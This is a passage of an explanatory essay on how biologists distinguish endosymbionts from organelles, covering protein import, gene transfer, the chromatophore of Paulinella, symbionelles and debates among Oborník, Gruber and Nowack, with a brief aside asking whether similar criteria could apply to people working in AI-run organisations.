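# Where an endosymbiont ends and an organelle begins

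## Endosymbionts, organelles and the question of the line

An endosymbiont is an organism that lives inside the cells of another organism, its host. Bacteria live this way in insects, amoebae, algae and many other hosts, and they often supply something the host cannot make, such as an essential nutrient or a usable form of nitrogen. An organelle is a specialised part of a cell. Most organelles are clearly the cell's own, but mitochondria, which release energy from food, and chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plants and algae, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells. *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) dates these events to more than 1.5 billion years ago.

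Textbooks nonetheless list both as organelles, so at some stage an organism became part of another organism. Biologists disagree about what that change consists of and how to recognise it in younger partnerships where it may be under way or recently complete.

### Cells, genomes and proteins

A cell is a small amount of watery fluid, the cytoplasm, inside a membrane made of two layers of fatty molecules. Oxygen and other very small molecules pass through easily, but sugars, salts and proteins hardly cross unless a channel or carrier in the membrane lets them through. A compartment with its own membrane is therefore chemically separate from the fluid around it, and most substances enter and leave it by particular routes.

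Proteins do most of a cell's chemical work. Each is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, and its function depends largely on the shape it folds into. A gene, which is a stretch of DNA, specifies the order of the amino acids. An organism's genome is all of its DNA. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA. A ribosome, a large molecular assembly, then moves along this RNA and joins amino acids in the order the copy specifies.

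Bacteria have their DNA loose in the cytoplasm. Eukaryotes, which include animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms, have almost all of theirs in a nucleus, a compartment enclosed by membranes. The rest is in the mitochondria and chloroplasts, which have small genomes and ribosomes of their own. Chloroplasts are one type of plastid, a family that also includes forms that no longer photosynthesise. A protein whose gene is in the nucleus is called nucleus-encoded, wherever in the cell it works.

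### How two organelles turned out to be former bacteria

The word "organelle" is older than the general acceptance of this history. The German zoologist Karl August Möbius usually gets the credit for proposing the diminutive, in 1884, for the working parts of single-celled organisms. Gruber (2019), in *What's in a name?*, points out that the term began as a comparison with the organs of animals, and that microscopists applied it to all sorts of structures regardless of their origin.

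The suspicion that plastids came from bacteria dates from the 1880s. In 1883 the botanist Andreas Schimper published a short note that gave the Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowsky a hint, which Mereschkowsky developed into a theory in 1905. The orthodox view at the time was that plastids were organs the plant cell had produced itself. *Endosymbiotic theories for eukaryote origin* (Martin, Garg and Zimorski, 2015) describes how Mereschkowsky compared the anatomy and physiology of plastids with those of cyanobacteria, the bacteria that photosynthesise as plants do, and concluded that plastids were foreign organisms that had entered the cell. He was wrong to think that red, green and brown algae had each acquired a different bacterium, and biologists now broadly agree on a single origin. According to *Are Cyanobacteria an Ancestor of Chloroplasts*, the idea remained well known but without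 support for decades.

The American biologist Lynn Margulis revived the endosymbiont hypothesis in 1967, in a paper that more than a dozen journals had reportedly turned down. *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis* (Gray, 2017) sets out her claim that mitochondria, plastids and the structures at the base of flagella (the whip-like tails with which many cells swim) had all once been free-living. Through the 1970s and into the 1980s, her supporters argued with biologists who held that organelles had arisen within the cell.

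Researchers settled the matter by comparing the gene sequences of organelles that have their own genomes with those of living bacteria. Plastid genes group with those of cyanobacteria, and mitochondrial genes with those of another bacterial group, the alphaproteobacteria. The case for mitochondria took longer because their genomes vary so much between species that some researchers doubted any bacterial connection. It grew much stronger when researchers examined the jakobids, single-celled organisms whose mitochondrial genome looks like a shrunken bacterial one. Nobody has found a genome in the flagellar apparatus, and no evidence supports that third of Margulis's proposal.

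Mitochondria and chloroplasts were called organelles before anyone had a test for whether a former bacterium qualified as one. Oborník (2019), in *In the beginning was the word*, concludes that the label rests on tradition alone. Gruber disagrees with him about what to do next, but concedes that for most scientists the two were organelles in a "you know it when you see it" kind of way. Later definitions started from features that mitochondria and chloroplasts share, so the fact that those two qualify is little evidence for any of these definitions. Harder tests are bodies that biologists were not considering when the term became established, such as the chromatophore, the photosynthetic body of the amoeba *Paulinella*, and the nitroplast, a nitrogen-fixing body in a marine alga that was named only in 2024.

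### How a protein reaches a mitochondrion

The most obvious feature mitochondria and chloroplasts share is that they make few of their own proteins. A human mitochondrion contains about 1,400 different proteins, and its own genome encodes 13 of them, according to Shankar and Meisinger (2026), in *Orchestrating mitochondrial protein import*. In yeast the figures are about 1,000 and eight. No known mitochondrial genome comes close to self-sufficiency. Sørensen and colleagues give a maximum of 66 proteins for mitochondria and 240 for plastids, while Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues (2024), in *Mitochondrial genomes revisited*, give a range for mitochondria from one or two to 67. The bacterial ancestor probably had thousands of genes. Over 99% of them have been lost or have moved into the nucleus, and biologists call the move to the nucleus endosymbiotic gene transfer.

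If a mitochondrial gene moves to the nucleus, its protein must be imported into the mitochondrion to work there. The same is true of every other nucleus-encoded protein that works in the mitochondrion.

1. A ribosome in the cytoplasm builds the protein with a targeting signal, a stretch of amino acids that directs it to a particular compartment. In about 60% of mitochondrial precursors, by the figure in *The role of the nucleus in the control of mitochondrial precursor proteins*, the signal is an extra piece at the front end. It coils into a helix with one water-repelling face and one positively charged face.
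2. Helper proteins, or chaperones, attach to the chain and keep it from folding up, because the channel ahead admits only a largely unfolded chain.
3. Receptors on the mitochondrion's outer surface, Tom20 and Tom22, bind the signal.
4. The chain threads through Tom40, a channel in the outer membrane. If its destination is the interior, it goes on through a second assembly, TIM23, in the inner membrane.
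5. Inside, an enzyme cuts off the signal, and the protein folds into its working shape.

Some mitochondrial proteins instead have their signal in the middle of the chain, where a different receptor, Tom70, binds it. *Dynamic disorder is crucial for mitochondrial protein import* cites an estimate that 20% of the proteins enter while the ribosome is still building them. Chloroplasts have a similar system, with one assembly (TOC) in the outer membrane and another (TIC) in the inner. A targeting signal that an enzyme removes on arrival is also called a transit peptide.

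The protein-import machinery of mitochondria and chloroplasts does something no bacterium does, and it did not come ready-made with their bacterial ancestors. Bacteria have machinery for moving proteins outwards, but Sørensen and colleagues stress that it cannot simply run in reverse. The import machinery combines some heavily altered parts of bacterial ancestry with parts that appeared only in eukaryotes.

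Import also brings in proteins whose genes never belonged to the endosymbiont. Gray notes that most of the proteins in both organelles appear not to come from the original bacterium. Some are the host's own. Others, especially in younger partnerships, come from horizontal gene transfer, the acquisition of genes from unrelated organisms, here bacteria other than the endosymbiont. The number of genes that have moved from endosymbiont to nucleus can therefore differ widely from the number of proteins that move from cytoplasm to endosymbiont.

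Gray lists the changes that had to happen on the way from symbiont to organelle: the cell wall was lost, new carriers for small molecules appeared, the genome shrank, transferred genes became active in the nucleus, their proteins gained signals to send them back, and many other proteins were recruited from elsewhere. Nobody can observe the intermediate stages, so he infers these steps by comparing present-day organelles with their closest bacterial relatives. He concludes that the change was gradual and took a long time. If he is right, we cannot use the history of mitochondria alone to identify a moment when the bacterium stopped being a bacterium.

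### Three kinds of integration

One way to organize the question is to ask in what respects the endosymbiont and its host have joined. In 2008 the biologists Patrick Keeling and John Archibald, commenting on the newly sequenced chromatophore genome, distinguished three aspects of this integration that much of the later literature uses.

Metabolic integration means that host and endosymbiont depend on each other's small molecules, as reef corals and the single-celled algae in their cells do. The algae photosynthesise, and many coral species cannot complete their life cycle without them, though the algae live more easily on their own. Gruber reports that sequencing several coral and algal genomes has revealed no sign of gene or protein transfer between the partners. Many coral species also lack vertical transmission, the passage of an endosymbiont from parent to offspring, so each generation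 picks up its algae from the sea.

Genetic integration means that imported nucleus-encoded proteins have replaced functions the endosymbiont has lost. Mitochondria are the clearest example, since they make only 13 of their 1,400 proteins themselves. Sørensen and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish this from metabolic integration. An endosymbiont that takes only small molecules from its host should, in theory, survive outside it if given the right nutrients, but one that has lost essential genes and relies on the host's proteins would need far more than nutrients. Their definition also allows for an intermediate case, in which the host sends effector proteins that change the endosymbiont's behaviour without replacing anything it has lost. Finding a host protein in an endosymbiont is therefore not enough to show genetic integration under this definition; one has to know what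 the protein does there.

Cellular integration concerns division and inheritance. *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled relative of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, contains a bacterium that divides in strict synchrony with its host, so the number of bacteria per cell stays fixed. Without such coupling, an endosymbiont might multiply faster than its host or fail to reach one of the daughter cells.

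Mitochondria rank high on all three scales, but coral algae rank high on only one. A single line is hard to draw because a symbiont can rank high on one scale and not on another. A biologist who draws it by genetic integration and one who draws it by coupled division will agree about mitochondria but may well disagree about an insect endosymbiont.

### What depends on the line

Where the line falls affects other questions in biology, such as how many times bacteria have become organelles. Oborník counts two, one event for mitochondria and one for plastids, and leaves *Paulinella* aside as recent and confined to few species. (Many algae acquired their plastids by taking in another alga that already had them, which is a separate matter.) Sørensen and colleagues also class the *Paulinella* chromatophore and the nitroplast as organelles, which makes four, and a looser test would add some of the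 bacteria that live in insects. The count bears directly on how hard it is for a bacterium to become an organelle.

Where the line falls also affects naming. Human mitochondria have no species name of their own and are classified as part of *Homo sapiens*, whereas an endosymbiont is a species in its own right, with a name separate from its host's. For Gruber, the practical meaning of calling something an organelle is that two species have become one. Oborník would instead classify mitochondria and plastids as bacteria for as long as they keep any genome. He suggests names such as "Mitovitrella brassicaformis" for the mitochondrion of the alga *Vitrella brassicaformis*, though he admits that the present rules of bacterial naming stand in the way. His scheme would also greatly increase the number of bacteria counted in a human body. The usual estimate is roughly 3.8 × 10¹³, and the scheme would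 add about 3 × 10¹⁵ on his assumption of 100 mitochondria per cell.

But Oborník's main worry is that the name of a thing decides which specialists study it and with what tools. His best evidence is the microsporidia, parasites that live inside the cells of animals. They are fungi or close kin to fungi, but for more than a century they were studied by protistologists, specialists in single-celled eukaryotes. The two fields describe cell structures in incompatible terms, and as a result, Oborník writes, nobody knows which structures in a microsporidian correspond to which in an ordinary fungus. He thinks something similar has happened with mitochondria, whose students seldom think of them as bacteria or apply bacteriological methods to them. The parallel is imperfect, because biologists had the ancestry of microsporidia wrong, whereas hardly anyone now disputes the ancestry of mitochondria.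 A researcher who knows that mitochondria were once bacteria can borrow from bacteriology whatever the label. Still, the microsporidia show that a classification can shape research for a very long time.

Oborník also compares the acquisition of chloroplasts to the domestication of animals and crops. Gruber considers the comparison and finds that domesticated species fall short of organelles, partly because so many have gone wild and thrived without people. If the terms can be used to discuss domestication, they can also be tried on human arrangements, including organisations in which AI software assigns, paces and judges people's work.

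What, if anything, separates an endosymbiont from an organelle? Could the same criteria show that people in an AI-run system had become components of it, meaning parts that depend on a larger whole for their continuation and are governed by it?

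## The view that protein import marks the line

Most biologists who draw a line between endosymbionts and organelles draw it at protein import, according to Sørensen and colleagues. On this view, an endosymbiont may depend on its host's nutrients and be unable to live anywhere else, but it still makes all its own proteins from its own genes. An organelle also takes in proteins made by the host. Versions of this view differ on whether any import is enough, whether the imported proteins must come from genes the endosymbiont once had, and whether the endosymbiont must need them to survive.

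### The criterion of 1985

Cavalier-Smith and Lee (1985), in *Protozoa as Hosts for Endosymbioses and the Conversion of Symbionts into Organelles*, argued that protozoa, single-celled eukaryotes such as amoebae, make good hosts because they readily take in particles from outside, they lack the rigid wall of plant and fungal cells, and many are large. They thought that turning a symbiont into an organelle was more complicated, and expected it to be rare, because mitochondria and chloroplasts do not encode all their own proteins. For every gene that moved from the symbiont to the nucleus, a mechanism had to evolve that could put the protein into or across the organelle's membranes.

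Later authors turned this into a definition, but their versions differ. Gruber reports the criterion as transfer of a gene to the nucleus and targeting of its product to the organelle. Oborník reports it that way too, but in his reply to Gruber he cites the same paper for the import of a nucleus-encoded protein, without mentioning transfer. In a third version, from the textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022), an organelle relies on host proteins for at least some functions other than nutrition.

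The abstract of the 1985 paper contains no one-line definition, but it comes closest to the version Gruber gives, since Cavalier-Smith and Lee treat import as something that transferred genes made necessary. Yet they single out organelles as not encoding all their own proteins, and a body could fit that description without ever having passed a gene to the nucleus. The choice between these definitions hardly mattered in 1985, because mitochondria and chloroplasts have transferred genes to the nucleus and also import proteins. It matters for a body that imports only proteins whose genes did not come from it, and the nitroplast may be one.

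### The exchange in Current Biology

In *The difference between organelles and endosymbionts*, a letter published in *Current Biology* in December 2006, Ursula Theissen and William Martin argued that organelles import proteins and endosymbionts do not. By this rule, an endosymbiont that has lost many genes and depends on its host for small molecules is still not an organelle if it makes every protein it uses.

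The two letters disagreed about the chromatophore of *Paulinella*. Gene sequences had recently shown that it descended from a different cyanobacterium than chloroplasts did, which suggested that photosynthetic organelles had originated twice independently. But nobody had yet found a host-made protein inside it, so under Theissen and Martin's rule it was an endosymbiont until someone did.

Debashish Bhattacharya and John Archibald wrote the reply. They returned to the subject with two colleagues in *How do endosymbionts become organelles?* (2007), where they call the chromatophore an organelle of recent origin. They list it with two other discoveries that had begun to blur the distinction between endosymbionts and organelles: some plastid proteins arrive by an unusual route, and some bacteria in psyllids (sap-feeding insects) have extraordinarily small genomes. They still keep the distinction,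 and use the new cases to show what is unique about plastids and mitochondria.

Gross and Bhattacharya (2011), in *Endosymbiont or host*, gave fuller reasons for calling the chromatophore an organelle, though they accepted that nobody had demonstrated protein import into it. Their reasons were that it divides in step with the amoeba, that its genome has few genes for carriers of small molecules, and, most important to them, that genes of chromatophore origin had turned up in the nucleus.

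Of the three grounds, only coupled division is a real alternative to import, and it is not a strong one, since the bacterium in *Angomonas deanei* also divides in step with its host. The other two are indirect evidence of import. A chromatophore that lacks genes for its own carriers probably has carriers the host made, and a photosynthesis gene in the nucleus is of little use to the chromatophore unless the gene's protein reaches it. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how much evidence of import to require. In 2012 researchers showed that the amoeba makes some of the chromatophore's photosynthetic proteins, so the chromatophore now meets Theissen and Martin's test as well.

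### Why import is hard to evolve

One reason to give protein import more weight than, for example, dependence on the host for food is that import is hard to acquire. The ancestors of mitochondria and chloroplasts were bacteria with two membranes, and such bacteria have several systems for moving proteins into or across these membranes. The Sec system moves unfolded proteins out across the inner membrane or inserts them into it, the Tat system moves folded proteins across the inner membrane, and the BAM system inserts barrel-shaped proteins into the outer membrane. All of these systems work outwards and cannot simply be reversed to import proteins.

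Researchers have had trouble tracing the origins of the parts of the import machinery that organelles use instead. Tom40, the mitochondrial outer-membrane channel, is related to another mitochondrial channel that seems to have arisen in early eukaryotes, and nobody has identified a bacterial precursor for either. The chloroplast channel, Toc75, belongs to the bacterial family that includes the central protein of BAM, but it forms its pore together with a protein that probably originated in eukaryotes. The core proteins of the inner assemblies of mitochondria arose by gene duplication from an unknown ancestor. A 1999 proposal derived them from bacterial amino acid carriers, but Gross and Bhattacharya point out that it rested on a partial comparison of 52 positions in five proteins, and Sørensen and colleagues report that later studies did not support it.

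It is also unclear what could have favoured the first steps. Cavalier-Smith (2006), in *Origin of mitochondria by intracellular enslavement of a photosynthetic purple bacterium*, holds that two innovations turned the bacterium into an organelle: complex import machinery, and carrier proteins in its inner membrane that extracted energy for the host. He calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Import machinery brought no advantage until the carriers were present, but the carriers are encoded in the nucleus, and in mitochondria today an import assembly called TIM22 inserts them into the membrane.

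Gross and Bhattacharya offer a way round this, which they call the outsiders' hypothesis. They propose that host proteins reached the outer membrane first, then the space between the membranes, then the inner membrane, and finally the interior. They reason that a host gene for an inner-membrane protein would have been useless until host proteins could cross the outer membrane efficiently. But the outer membrane contains porins, barrel-shaped channels that let small molecules through, so a host that could control their assembly could immediately regulate the movement of those molecules.

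Models in which the host supplied the import machinery also explain why that machinery would have evolved in the host's genome. Bacteria confined to host cells live in small populations and have no outside DNA with which to repair damaged genes. Harmful mutations build up, the genome shrinks, and natural selection becomes less effective even on essential genes, so a new molecular machine is unlikely to evolve there. The host still needed its endosymbiont to work, so selection favoured host genes that took over failing functions. Models in which the endosymbiont's own genome supplied the first import machinery have to explain why the genes for that machinery are now in the nucleus for every mitochondrion and plastid that researchers have examined.

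If Gross and Bhattacharya are right, protein import did not begin at one moment. A host protein in the outer membrane has become part of the endosymbiont's surface but has not entered its interior, so a definition of an organelle based on import has to specify whether reaching the outer membrane is enough.

The argument from difficulty is also limited because it relies on the import machinery of mitochondria and chloroplasts, which evolved over more than a billion years. Eukaryotic cells already have a secretory pathway, which packs proteins into small membrane bubbles called vesicles and delivers them to the cell surface or to other compartments. A host could use this pathway to send proteins to its endosymbiont, and the evidence from *Paulinella* points to such a route. However, a vesicle that fuses with the outermost membrane carries its proteins across only that membrane, and how they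 cross the next one is unclear. The first import may therefore have been easier than the mitochondrial machinery suggests, but a bacterium and its host still could not do it from the start.

### What import makes possible

The other reason for putting the line here is that import lets the host's genes replace the endosymbiont's. When an endosymbiont breaks open inside its host, some of its DNA can end up in the nucleus. If a whole gene arrives there and the host begins to make its protein, the cell then has two copies of the gene, one in each genome.

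If the protein made from the nuclear copy of an endosymbiont gene cannot reach the endosymbiont, that copy contributes nothing there, and mutations accumulate in it until it decays or, occasionally, takes on a new function. If the protein can reach the endosymbiont, either copy is enough and the cell can lose one. Losing the nuclear copy restores the original state, and another copy may arrive later, but losing the endosymbiont's copy is close to permanent, because an endosymbiont confined to its host has little chance of picking up a replacement. Genes therefore collect in the nucleus over a long time. Biologists call this a gene transfer ratchet. It depends on import, because without import the endosymbiont could not survive the loss of its own copy of any gene it needed.

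Dinotoms suggest what happens without protein import. They are dinoflagellates, a group of mostly single-celled organisms, that house another alga, a diatom, inside their cells. Oborník describes how the diatom divides in step with its host but still has its own nucleus, its own mitochondria and ordinary diatom plastids. Very probably it receives no proteins encoded in the dinoflagellate's nucleus. He attributes this to the single membrane around the diatom, which does not allow the usual kind of import, and he thinks the lack of import explains why the diatom has stayed so intact. Dinotoms fit the argument well, but they cannot show whether the lack of import kept the diatom intact or the reverse. If a diatom has kept all its genes, there is little selection for host proteins that could replace them.

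### Dependence on imported proteins

By 2014 researchers had reported host-made proteins inside bacteria that live in legume roots, weevils and aphids, and biologists had long called these bacteria endosymbionts. Eva Nowack, a biologist at Düsseldorf and one of Sørensen's co-authors, concluded that protein import alone could no longer separate endosymbionts from organelles. She also questioned the usual order, in which genes move to the nucleus first and import then evolves to deliver their products. As Gruber summarises her account, the host may start sending proteins early, to control the endosymbiont. Nuclear genes can then make up for genes the endosymbiont loses, and the endosymbiont comes to depend on the host for their products.

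Nowack counts an endosymbiont as an organelle once gene loss has left it unable to survive and multiply without importing proteins encoded in the host's nucleus. The genes for these proteins may have come from the endosymbiont, from other bacteria by horizontal gene transfer, or from the host itself. She also requires that the endosymbiont be transmitted vertically and benefit the host in some way.

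This criterion is stricter than protein import alone. The bacteria in legume roots take in plant peptides (short protein chains) that change their shape and physiology, but they are not bound to the plant, so Nowack still classes them as endosymbionts. The status of an endosymbiont that imports a protein of unknown function remains undecided. The requirement of vertical transmission excludes parasites that need host proteins but spread by infecting one host after another.

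The benefit condition excludes harmful inherited passengers. Oborník raises the case of viruses, which he calls probably the most closely host-integrated biological entities known. A virus cannot multiply without the host cell, the host's genes can encode its whole protein envelope, and a latent virus can sit in the host's DNA and pass to the next generation with it. Nobody calls viruses organelles. Most would fail the benefit condition, but a simpler reason to exclude them is that a virus is not a cell and does not import proteins across its own membranes; the host's machinery builds it.

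Benefit is the hardest of Nowack's conditions to defend. Oborník notes that the host's ancestor already had pathways for some of the services biologists credit to organelles, such as making fatty acids or the iron-sulphur clusters that many proteins need. The organelle's pathways replaced the ancestor's. Photosynthesis and aerobic respiration were real gains, but some plastids and mitochondria have since lost them and are still organelles. Gruber objects that whether a partnership counts as beneficial depends on one's point of view. Sørensen and colleagues, including Nowack, define genetic integration without mentioning benefit or vertical transmission. Without the benefit condition, an inherited parasite that had come to need its host's proteins would count as an organelle, which is awkward but perhaps acceptable.

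Dependence is harder to test than import. Researchers can look at which genes an endosymbiont has lost. A missing gene for making an amino acid is weak evidence, because the host may supply the amino acid rather than the enzyme that makes it. If the genes for copying DNA or making proteins are missing, small molecules can't readily make up for the loss, and the most likely explanation is that proteins come in from outside. But another of the endosymbiont's own proteins might have taken over the work. A direct test would be to disable the nuclear gene for an imported protein and see whether the endosymbiont stops multiplying. Researchers have the genetic tools to try this in *Angomonas deanei*. In *Paulinella* they had no way of altering genes when Nowack wrote, and she expected difficulties because the amoeba grows extremely slowly, does not grow on solid media and lives inside a silica shell.

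Gruber prefers a different criterion but concedes that protein targeting is easier to test. That advantage belongs mainly to the criterion of import alone, and Nowack's version keeps only part of it.

### Whether one gene is enough

If transferring a gene and then importing its protein makes an organelle, Oborník asks in his main objection, "is one such gene enough?" He compares the endosymbiont to a patient who cannot make a protein and gets it from outside. People with diabetes are no less human for injecting insulin, which genetically modified bacteria can make.

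The objection succeeds against the 1985 criterion as Oborník gives it, because a bacterium could import one protein that it could easily do without, and it would be arbitrary to call the bacterium an organelle for that reason. The objection is much weaker against Nowack's criterion, because she asks whether the endosymbiont can live without the protein, however many genes are involved. A single transferred gene may be enough, but only if the endosymbiont cannot survive without it. *Endosymbiosis* makes a similar point about mitochondria, that the bacterial ancestor's dependence was cemented once it had moved a single gene essential to itself into the host's genome.

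The comparison with the patient also fails on inheritance. Most people can make insulin, and the patient's children probably will too. Even if the whole human species lost the gene and lived on injections, each generation would have to obtain its own insulin from an outside source. An endosymbiont in Nowack's sense gets its protein from a gene in its host's nucleus, and that gene passes to the next generation together with the endosymbiont. A mutation that destroys the gene harms both the endosymbiont and its host. Vertical transmission is therefore an important part of the answer to Oborník, which would be much weaker if the criterion mentioned only dependence.

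Oborník could answer that dependence on small molecules can be just as permanent. He points out that bacteria in mixed communities also lose genes and come to rely strictly on their neighbours, yet nobody doubts that they are bacteria, which supports his proposal to class mitochondria as bacteria too. A defender of the import view can reply that these neighbours mostly supply each other with small molecules, which a cell can take from any source, including a laboratory broth. Adding a missing protein to the broth would not help a bacterium that cannot take it in. An endosymbiont that imports a protein depends on its host for both the protein and the route by which it enters.

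This is a real difference, though it may be small where Nowack draws the line. Two endosymbionts with nearly identical genomes could fall on opposite sides because one has lost an essential gene that its host replaces and the other has not. The second could in theory live outside its host on the right nutrients, but in practice it may depend on its host just as much as the first, because its host's cells may be the only place where all those nutrients occur together.

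## The view that there is no sharp line

Because of borderline cases like these, some biologists think it is a mistake to look for a line. They hold that endosymbionts become integrated with their hosts gradually, so the point at which one counts as an organelle is largely a matter of convention. Most of them still use both "endosymbiont" and "organelle". Oborník goes further and would class mitochondria and plastids as bacteria.

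### Three scales without a cut-off

Keeling and Archibald (2008), in *Organelle evolution*, treated genetic, cellular and metabolic integration as separate scales. Their genetic scale covered both the number of nuclear genes whose products go to the endosymbiont and the number of genes the endosymbiont has lost. According to Gruber, they considered all three criteria soft and predicted that a line between organelles and endosymbionts would "never be completely unambiguous".

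Gene numbers show why. The counts below come from Oborník (2022), in *Organellar Evolution*, except the figure for endosymbionts, which Sørensen and colleagues give.

| Body | Usual label | Protein-coding genes in its own genome |
|---|---|---|
| Chromatophore of *Paulinella* | organelle, after some dispute | 867 |
| Plastid of the red alga *Porphyridium purpureum* | organelle | 224 |
| Inherited endosymbionts with the smallest genomes | endosymbiont | 200 or fewer |
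| Plastid of thale cress, a small flowering plant | organelle | 85 |
| Human mitochondrion | organelle | 13 |
| Mitochondrion of the alga *Chromera velia* | organelle | 2 |
| Plastid of the colourless green alga *Polytomella* | organelle | 0 |

Some endosymbionts have fewer genes than the red alga's plastid and less than a quarter as many as the chromatophore, so no cutoff in gene number separates organelles from endosymbionts. Counting imported proteins might separate them better, but researchers have surveyed the full protein content of very few endosymbionts.

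Inheritance also varies by degree, even among organelles. Gruber notes that plastid genomes can pass from one plant species to another through grafts, and Oborník notes that mitochondria sometimes move between cancer cells. Some insect endosymbionts pass only from parent to offspring, while others also spread between hosts, occasionally of different species.

Even a cell's metabolic dependence on an organelle can end. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled eukaryote that lives without oxygen, has no mitochondria. Its ancestors acquired bacterial genes for making iron-sulphur clusters, which mitochondria usually make, and could then live without mitochondria. The parasite *Cryptosporidium* has lost its plastid, and Oborník attributes such losses to parasites' ability to take from their hosts what the plastid used to make.

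Keeling and Archibald give no rule for combining their three scales. The diatom inside a dinotom ranks high on the cellular scale, very low on the genetic one and somewhere between on the metabolic one. It photosynthesises for its host, but each partner has its own pathways for making the amino acid tryptophan and haem, an iron compound that many proteins need. An insect endosymbiont may have lost most of its genes and still not divide in step with its host's cells. The scales give no way to decide which of the two is more integrated overall, so "degree of integration" is not a single quantity, and biologists can at best place each partnership on each scale separately.

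### What a line would have to rest on

The German botanist Peter Sitte had encountered a similar difficulty by 1993. He used "intertaxonic combination" for the process in which partners from different taxonomic groups form a stable, obligatory system, with one living inside the other's cells. Gruber reports that Sitte found the term hard to define and rejected four tests as insufficient on their own: the partners evolve together, one lives inside the other's cells, the partnership is obligatory, and genes have passed between them.

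Each test has counterexamples when used alone. Flowers and their pollinators evolve together, many dangerous bacteria live inside human cells, and many corals depend on algae that they pick up from the sea, but none of these partners is an organelle. Gene exchange has a counterexample too. Oborník mentions that *Legionella*, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease, has more than 100 proteins that resemble those of eukaryotes, and it is not considered an organelle. However, a combination of tests might still work even if each one fails alone, and Nowack's criterion is such a combination.

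John McCutcheon and Patrick Keeling returned to the question in 2014, after researchers found a protein made by the pea aphid inside the aphid's bacterial endosymbiont. Toyohashi University of Technology presented the finding as integration "to the extent of 'organellogenesis'". McCutcheon and Keeling asked whether there is any line between symbionts and organelles. If there is, they wrote, it should be based on "evolutionary and mechanistic distinctions", not "perceived differences born of tradition".

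Their condition rules out the common argument that insect endosymbionts are not organelles because biologists have never called them that, but it still allows other ways of drawing a line. Theissen and Martin's test meets the condition because it is based on a mechanism, the import of proteins. Gruber says he could not agree more with McCutcheon and Keeling, and then proposes his own line, based on whether host and endosymbiont can still form new species separately. McCutcheon (2016), in *From microbiology to cell biology*, describes the change as gradual, writing that mitochondria and chloroplasts "used to be bacteria" and became more and more integrated into their hosts.

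### Symbionelles

Another response to the middle cases is to name them. In 2014, Reyes-Prieto, Latorre and Moya proposed "symbionelle" for insect endosymbionts whose genomes are smaller than that of a minimal cell. They defined a minimal cell as a theoretical cell with just enough genes to live freely in a very rich medium. *The Minimal Translation Machinery* lists three things that a minimal cell's genome must provide: the means to maintain and use its genetic information, a metabolism that meets basic needs for energy and building materials, and an envelope that encloses the cell and lets it interact with its surroundings and reproduce. A bacterium with a genome below this minimum cannot live alone on any medium, so it must depend on the host or on another endosymbiont.

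The insect endosymbionts with the smallest known genomes are the obvious candidates for intermediate cases between cell and organelle. Tamames, Gil and colleagues (2007), in *The frontier between cell and organelle*, examined *Carsonella*, which lives in a sap-feeding psyllid and has a genome of 159,662 base pairs. *Genome Analysis of a Verrucomicrobial Endosymbiont With a Tiny Genome* gives about 112,000 base pairs for *Nasuia*, 139,000 for *Tremblaya* and 144,000 for *Hodgkinia*. By comparison, the nitrogen-fixing bacteria of legume roots have genomes of 5 to 10 million base pairs.

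A bacterium with a very small genome must depend on another organism, but genome size does not show which one. *Nasuia* and *Hodgkinia* each share their insect with a second bacterium, *Sulcia*. *Tremblaya*, which lives in mealybugs, has another bacterium, *Moranella*, inside its cells, and the two genomes together encode many of the enzymes that make the amino acids the insect needs. A symbionelle may therefore be more closely integrated with a neighbouring bacterium than with its host. *Carsonella* has no such partner, so the case that it depends on its host is more direct.

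Reyes-Prieto and her colleagues still distinguish symbionelles from organelles, and Gruber lists their reasons. Mitochondria and plastids have a double membrane, depend on protein import, divide in step with the host cell and evolved in single-celled organisms. Two of these reasons are weak. Many algae have plastids with three or four membranes, and biologists still call those plastids organelles. Division in step with the host cell also occurs outside organelles, for instance in the bacterium that lives inside *Angomonas deanei*.

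Gene transfer to the host is more likely in single-celled organisms, because the cell's descendants inherit a gene that enters its nucleus. Insects mostly keep their endosymbionts in specialised cells that do not pass genes to the insect's offspring, so a gene that enters the nucleus there usually dies with the insect. This difference affects how organelles come about, but it is little help in judging what a given endosymbiont has become. Some endosymbionts with tiny genomes also live in single-celled hosts, such as *Pinguicoccus*, which lives in a ciliate. *Genome Analysis of a Verrucomicrobial Endosymbiont With a Tiny Genome* proposes that *Pinguicoccus* supplies its host with iron-sulphur clusters and fatty acids, which mitochondria and plastids also typically produce.

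The remaining criterion is dependence on protein import, which Nowack defends. "Symbionelle" is a useful name for endosymbionts that could not live alone, but the same criterion is still what separates them from organelles.

### Mitochondria as bacteria

In 2011 the microbiologist Mark Pallen asked, in the title of a paper, whether it was time to recognise that mitochondria are bacteria. Oborník took up the proposal in 2019 and extended it to plastids. He argues that symbiotic bacteria can have the traits that were supposed to distinguish organelles: they can use proteins their own DNA does not encode, be unable to live without the host, and be essential to it. He also argues that mitochondria and plastids should be classified with bacteria because they descend from them.

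Oborník's other reasons come from research practice. Besides the microsporidia, he names three groups that the wrong specialists studied. Mycologists worked on oomycetes, which are not fungi, while protistologists worked on myxosporidia, which are animals, and helicosporidia, which are green algae. He sees the same problem with mitochondria and plastids. Medicine is an exception, in his view, because doctors can use the antibiotic rifampin against the malaria parasite *Plasmodium*, a eukaryote. He interprets this as treating the parasite's organelles as bacteria.

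The malaria example supports his claim that the bacterial ancestry of organelles matters in practice, which hardly anyone disputes. It is weaker support for renaming organelles, because doctors found the use for rifampin under the existing name. Gruber, who rejects the new classification, also says that doctors should keep the bacterial nature of mitochondria in mind when they use antibiotics.

Oborník accepts one border. He writes that an endosymbiont becomes a true organelle when it loses its whole genome, and with it the last of its autonomy. His examples are the plastid of *Polytomella* and mitosomes, the remnants of mitochondria in some organisms that live without oxygen. This border is sharp and easy to test, and it is worth taking seriously because a body without DNA has no mutations of its own to pass on.

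But his objection to the import criterion, "is one such gene enough?", also applies here. The mitochondrial genome of *Chromera velia* encodes two proteins. The mitochondria of *Amoebophrya ceratii*, a parasitic dinoflagellate, also respire with oxygen but appear to have no genome. Under Oborník's rule the first is a bacterium and the second an organelle, though nuclear genes encode nearly all the proteins of both. If one transferred gene is not enough to make a bacterium an organelle, it is hard to see why one or two remaining genes should keep it a bacterium.

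### Whether a vague border means no difference

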